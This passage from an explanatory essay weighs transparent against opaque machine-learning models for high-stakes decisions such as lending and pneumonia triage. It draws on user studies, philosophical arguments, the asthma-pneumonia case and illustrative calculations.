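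People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though on ordinary apartments they would have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

The researchers tested whether people would catch a serious mistake by including an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. In the first, second and fourth experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The published test statistics imply small to moderate differences of roughly 0.19, 0.34 and 0.37 standard deviations. In a random pair with one participant from each group, the one who hadn't seen the weights would have made the larger correction about 55% to 60% of the time.

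The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, it disappeared for people who got a warning in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the unusual combination because the weights gave them too much to look at.

However, the researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the model's weights and noticed that it would overvalue bathrooms. They say this would have been much harder with a black box. So transparency helped experts who were looking for weaknesses in the model, rather than members of the public checking one price after another. A bank could apply both findings by having specialists read the model in advance and showing staff a warning about unusual cases.

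### Understanding a model on policy data

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) recruited people who knew the subject, though the decisions were still imaginary. It surveyed 168 people who worked in education about models that predicted which students would fail, and 168 who worked in real estate about models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one transparent model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box, with or without SHAP explanations. They had to predict the model's output for one case and name its most important feature.

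People's performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of model on either task (p-values ranged from 0.087 to 0.296), but they found the transparent models more confusing. The tree caused particular trouble, with many people assuming that the question at the top, or one at the bottom, was the most important. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 chose one feature as the most important, 24 chose another and 20 a third, whereas 75 of the 88 who saw the black box with SHAP explanations agreed on one feature.

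This doesn't show that the black box was as easy to understand, because a non-significant result can't establish that two things are equal. The black box was also partly explained, since everyone saw a ranking of the model's features by importance. Some people misread the second task and named the feature that mattered most for the one case in front of them. Most importantly, neither task asked anyone to find a mistake, and a person who predicts a model's output correctly may still fail to notice that the output is wrong.

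### Clinicians with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested error detection more directly in an experiment published in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half the clinicians also got explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

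| Help from the AI | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard one did good. Explanations recovered about two percentage points of the loss, with a margin of error from almost three points worse to seven points better. They may help a little, but they clearly don't undo the damage.

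The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' accuracy fell even though the explanations visibly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians may not have known how to read the highlighted areas, or may have assumed that the model had found something they had missed.

### Later experiments

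Other medical results are similar. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which areas of the scan had influenced it. The second rise wasn't statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, counterfactual images beat LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the 118 participants weren't clinicians. People can also be satisfied with an explanation that leads them to accept a wrong answer.

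Two experiments from 2026 also found little benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people solved visual puzzles after seeing an AI's answer, then again after seeing an explanation of it. With the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 24 of the 80 people who saw only a prediction ended up more accurate than the AI. The rate was similar with a neutral explanation but lower with explanations that a language model had written to be either more or less persuasive.

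The literature review in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several studies in which explanations made people more accurate. It also lists one in which explanations based on features tended to make people rely too much on an AI that was wrong. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests why results vary. Its reanalysis of two earlier studies finds that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people hadn't already taken into account.

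A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues also found that people did better with explained AI predictions than with no AI, but no better than with the predictions alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that AI explanations made no significant difference.

### Evidence about the people decided upon

Nearly all of these participants, like the loan officer, received an output about someone or something else and had to decide what to do with it. The borrower instead wants to know whether a decision already made about her was wrong.

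People in different roles can want different things from an explanation. Yaniv Yacoby and colleagues (2022) asked eight US state judges to think aloud while using a risk tool that gave counterfactuals, which show how different facts would have changed a defendant's score. The judges first mistook the counterfactuals for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood what the counterfactuals were, they ignored them because their job was to judge the actual person. The defendant might have cared a great deal about which fact would have changed the score.

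The most relevant research on people affected by automated decisions is mostly about how they feel. In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues asked people to read about automated decisions, such as those on loans and insurance, with different kinds of explanation, and to rate how just the decisions were. These ratings don't measure whether an explanation helps people find errors, because a person can think a decision is fair even when it is based on someone else's debts.

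Explanations may work better for the borrower than for the loan officer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* describes an explanation as helpful when a person can combine it with something else she knows, and the borrower knows what she owes. If the letter wrongly lists debts of $20,000, she can spot the mistake immediately, while the loan officer has only the same faulty record. Glenn Rodriguez found the wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment this way. The borrower's advantage covers only facts about herself, and she is no better able than the officer to tell whether the model weighs those facts sensibly.

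Rodriguez is one case, though, and the experiments described here don't test the idea. A direct test would give applicants a refusal based on a record with a planted error, and compare how many found the error when given the full rule, a counterfactual, a list of reasons or no explanation.

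## Should a more accurate opaque system be preferred?

If an opaque system makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives, choosing a transparent one means accepting more wrong diagnoses or more wrong loan refusals. Some philosophers and computer scientists think explanations are rarely worth the extra mistakes.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for accuracy in 2019. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials showed they were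 wrong. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" and concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation where people know as little about causes as they do in medicine.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expressed a similar view in a question on Twitter in 2020. He imagined a cancer patient choosing between a robot surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%, and asked whether people wanted the robot to be illegal. In this example, a ban would mean 100 fewer cures for every 1,000 patients.

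Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain why testing might be enough. They rely on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. In their example, an opaque program calculates chemotherapy doses. Doctors are justified in trusting a dose if the program gets doses right most of the time, and there are four kinds of evidence that it does:

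- its answers match known solutions and experimental data
- its results don't depend on some arbitrary feature of the model
- similar systems have a good record in use
- experts in the field endorse it

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't replace this evidence. If a second program explains the first, doctors need a reason to trust the second program, and so on. This is a fair objection to surrogates and other post-hoc explanations, but not to a three-rule list, which needs no second program to explain it. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent. They present reliabilism as an approach that doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable.

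In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. Their first is that being justified in believing an output doesn't mean being justified in acting on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors who both put safety first could still respond differently. One might give antibiotics immediately, while the other might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

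### Are human decisions any more transparent?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect critics of a double standard. They think people expect too much of algorithms, possibly from overestimating how transparent human decisions are. A doctor might explain a diagnosis by mentioning a shadow on an X-ray, and nobody asks her which neurons were involved. If such reasons are enough from a doctor, they should be enough from an algorithm too.

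In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the argument that, because opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. This inference is doubtful even if the claim about human decision makers is true, because people and machines could both be too opaque. If a bank's loan officers refuse applicants on a hunch, that is a reason to require better reasons from the officers, as American credit law does, not to accept unexplained refusals from a model.

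Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2021 that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard than people. When a technical detail causes a machine to malfunction, nobody can understand the fault without an explanation of the machine's design. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and two planes crashed. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was about to stall wouldn't have told engineers what to fix.

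Human explanations can also affect later behaviour. A doctor who says that she admits anyone breathing more than 30 times a minute has some reason to do the same for the next patient, and her colleagues can hold her to it. A LIME explanation has no such effect on the model it describes. A model used in 100 hospitals can also repeat one mistake in all of them, while a doctor's mistaken belief affects her own patients.

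### Explanations that people are owed

Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation that doesn't depend on whether explanations make decisions more accurate. She argues that people need explanations from powerful institutions to look after their own interests. A borrower who knows a bank's rules can plan, for example by paying off a credit card before she applies. After a refusal, she can object that the bank broke its rules or that the rules are unfair.

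*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that opacity can hide important ways for people to affect an algorithm's outcomes. This can undermine their autonomy even if the algorithm is reliable and fair, so better test results wouldn't remove the problem.

The argument is stronger for loans than for emergency medicine, because a pneumonia patient can't change her age and mainly wants to survive. The argument also doesn't always require a transparent model, since a borrower can learn what to change from a true counterfactual explanation. But she needs to know the bank's rule to argue that it is unfair. Neither argument shows how many extra mistakes we should accept in exchange for an explanation.

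### Asthma and pneumonia

London, like Durán and Jongsma, relies on testing, but tests can measure the wrong thing. The standard example is a mid-1990s study of pneumonia, which leads to more than a million US hospital admissions a year (Brunel University seminar slides, 2018). Researchers compared several machine learning methods for predicting which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

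Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule described a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died at a lower rate than the general population. Without that care, they would have been at much higher risk. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, the patients who most needed admission could have died.

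Testing on held-out records wouldn't have revealed this problem. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home (invented figures). A model that puts their risk at 5% matches the test records, because those patients also had intensive care. If a hospital then sends 1,000 of them home, 200 die instead of 50. Correcting the model would lower its measured accuracy, because it would then predict deaths that didn't occur in the records.

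The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that problem, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they didn't know what else needed fixing. Pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care and so have looked safe to send home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but which they could correct by changing a single weight.

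Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets and applied better transparent models to it. The dataset described 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, using 46 features for each. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also tested the methods on the much larger task of predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days.

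| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GAM with pairwise terms was the best model in the table for pneumonia and almost level with boosted trees for readmission. The table doesn't include the neural networks, but Caruana and colleagues say these had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them at about 0.86. So the transparent model roughly matched the neural networks that the 1990s researchers had decided not to use, but the study doesn't show that it beat them.

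The new model had learned the asthma pattern too. Each of its terms adds to or subtracts from a patient's risk score, which is the logarithm of the odds of dying. Suppose a patient without asthma has a predicted risk of 10%, which is a score of about −2.2, and the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented value). The same patient with asthma would have a score of −2.5, or a risk of 7.6%. A doctor can change the term to +0.3, which raises the predicted risk to 13% and leaves the rest of the model the same.

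The curves also exposed problems that the 1990s team hadn't noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower risk, perhaps because patients with these conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, which meant that it was either not measured or assumed to be normal.

However, reading a model can raise suspicions about its rules but can't confirm them. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they already knew asthma was dangerous. The model also showed a jump in risk at age 86, and Caruana and colleagues couldn't tell whether the jump arose because doctors treated older patients differently or was an artefact.

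London draws a different lesson from the study. In his view, the model correctly predicted who dies under normal care, which its data could show. The mistake was to use it to predict who would die without that care. Interpretability can even encourage such mistakes, because people may take an association they can read in the model for a cause.

He is right about the mistake, but the readable rule revealed it before any patient was sent home, whereas a trial of the neural network might have revealed it through patients' deaths. The rule came from a separate model trained on similar data, which suggests a compromise. A hospital could use a transparent model to look for problems in its records and an opaque one for patients. But a more accurate model may have learned harmful patterns that the transparent one missed, which was what worried the 1990s team.

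Doboszewski and Elder accept that a method can be reliable without being interpretable, but would trust opaque methods in black hole imaging only where other methods provide independent checks. Testing a medical model on held-out records from the same hospitals is not an independent check, because those records reflect the same treatment decisions as the training records.

### Is the robot surgeon a false choice?

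Rudin and colleagues argue that the choice in the surgeon example is "moot" once someone builds an interpretable robot surgeon. They see no reason to expect that robot to perform worse than an opaque one, because interpretable models can already handle the hardest image benchmarks.

This doesn't help a patient who needs an operation now, because nobody has built an equally good interpretable surgeon. The evidence is also weaker than they suggest. Interpretable image models usually lost a few percentage points of accuracy, and people could follow only part of their computation. Surgery is even less like the tabular data on which transparent models do well. An equally good interpretable surgeon may be possible, but that is a prediction.

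The reply works better as advice to research funders. A hospital planning a robot for ten years from now can fund transparent designs as well as opaque ones, so it isn't limited to Hinton's two options.

Another weakness of the example is that it assumes the cure rates are accurate. The table gives invented results for 1,000 patients per surgeon.

| | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Early cancers | 855 of 900 cured (95%) | 490 of 500 cured (98%) |
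| Late cancers | 45 of 100 cured (45%) | 310 of 500 cured (62%) |
| All patients | 900 of 1,000 cured (90%) | 800 of 1,000 cured (80%) |

The human is better with both kinds of cancer, and the robot has the higher overall cure rate only because it got easier patients. Anyone comparing the two needs to know this, but doesn't need to know how the robot works. Assigning patients to the two surgeons at random would show which is better. If the robot still cured 90% and the human 80%, Hinton's argument would be very persuasive.

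### Three rules for choosing a model

Requiring transparent models for high-stakes decisions makes sense only if explanations prevent more harm than the lost accuracy causes, or if people are owed explanations anyway. The higher the stakes, the more harm lost accuracy can do. Caruana (2017) comes close to this requirement for healthcare. He imagines a model trained on data from a million patients that scores an AUC of 0.95, and says it isn't safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. Hamilton Mann, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, advises leaders to put explainability first where a wrong decision could cause serious harm, even if the model performs somewhat worse.

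Rudin has proposed a less strict rule that would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate transparent model exists. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril has revived the idea. As Guillaud (2026) reports in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, Kayser-Bril thinks lawmakers could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. He thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a few conditions that a person can apply in their head.

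London would allow opaque models that regulators have approved for a specific task, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions. Developers would first compare each model with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

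To compare the rules, suppose a hospital group sees 10,000 pneumonia patients a year and wants a model to decide who can go home. On past records, an opaque model sends home 100 patients who needed a bed. A transparent model in which doctors have corrected the asthma term sends home 120. Both models unnecessarily admit the same number of people. The opaque model may also have a hidden flaw like the asthma pattern. This flaw wouldn't show up in the records, but it would send home another 60 patients who needed a bed.

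| Rule | Model used | Dangerous discharges a year without a hidden flaw | With a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent models only | Transparent | 120 | 120 |
| Opaque only if no transparent model is as accurate | Opaque | 100 | 160 |
| Opaque only after a successful trial | Whichever does better in the trial | 100 | 120 |

Without a trial, the choice depends on how likely the flaw is. If its probability is $q$, the expected number of dangerous discharges with the opaque model is $100 + 60q$, which is below 120 only if $q$ is less than one in three. Caruana and colleagues found two suspicious patterns besides asthma in a single dataset, so a hospital shouldn't assume the probability is low.

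The rule that Rudin and Kayser-Bril favour also depends on what counts as equally accurate. If a regulator ignores differences of up to half a percentage point, or 50 patients in 10,000, the 20-patient gap doesn't count and the hospital has to use the transparent model. Someone must also search for a good transparent model, and a company that sells opaque ones has little reason to search hard. For this situation, Rudin has suggested a milder requirement, that anyone introducing an opaque model must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

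A trial gives the best result in both columns, but the table does not show how large the trial would have to be or how many patients it could harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 100 and 120 dangerous discharges, at the usual 5% significance level, the hospitals would need about 43,000 patients in each half of the trial, which would take more than eight years. Detecting the hidden flaw would take about 13,500 patients in each half, and the opaque model would send home about 54 more patients who needed a bed than the transparent one would have. The hospitals could run a smaller trial by randomising only the patients on whom the two models disagree.

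For a difference as small as 20 in 10,000, the transparent model is more sensible because the benefit is too small to confirm in a reasonable time and a hidden flaw could easily outweigh it. But a trial with about 200 patients per surgeon would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Hinton's, and if the robot did better, a ban would lead to avoidable deaths.

Trials are harder to run in lending and bail. A bank doesn't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a trial would require it to lend to some people its model rates as too risky. A court would have to release defendants whom the model rates as dangerous. People also have a strong claim to an explanation of these decisions, and the measured accuracy gaps between transparent and opaque models on such data are usually small. Rudin's rule therefore suits lending and bail better than surgery, provided that someone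 independent of the seller looks for the transparent model.
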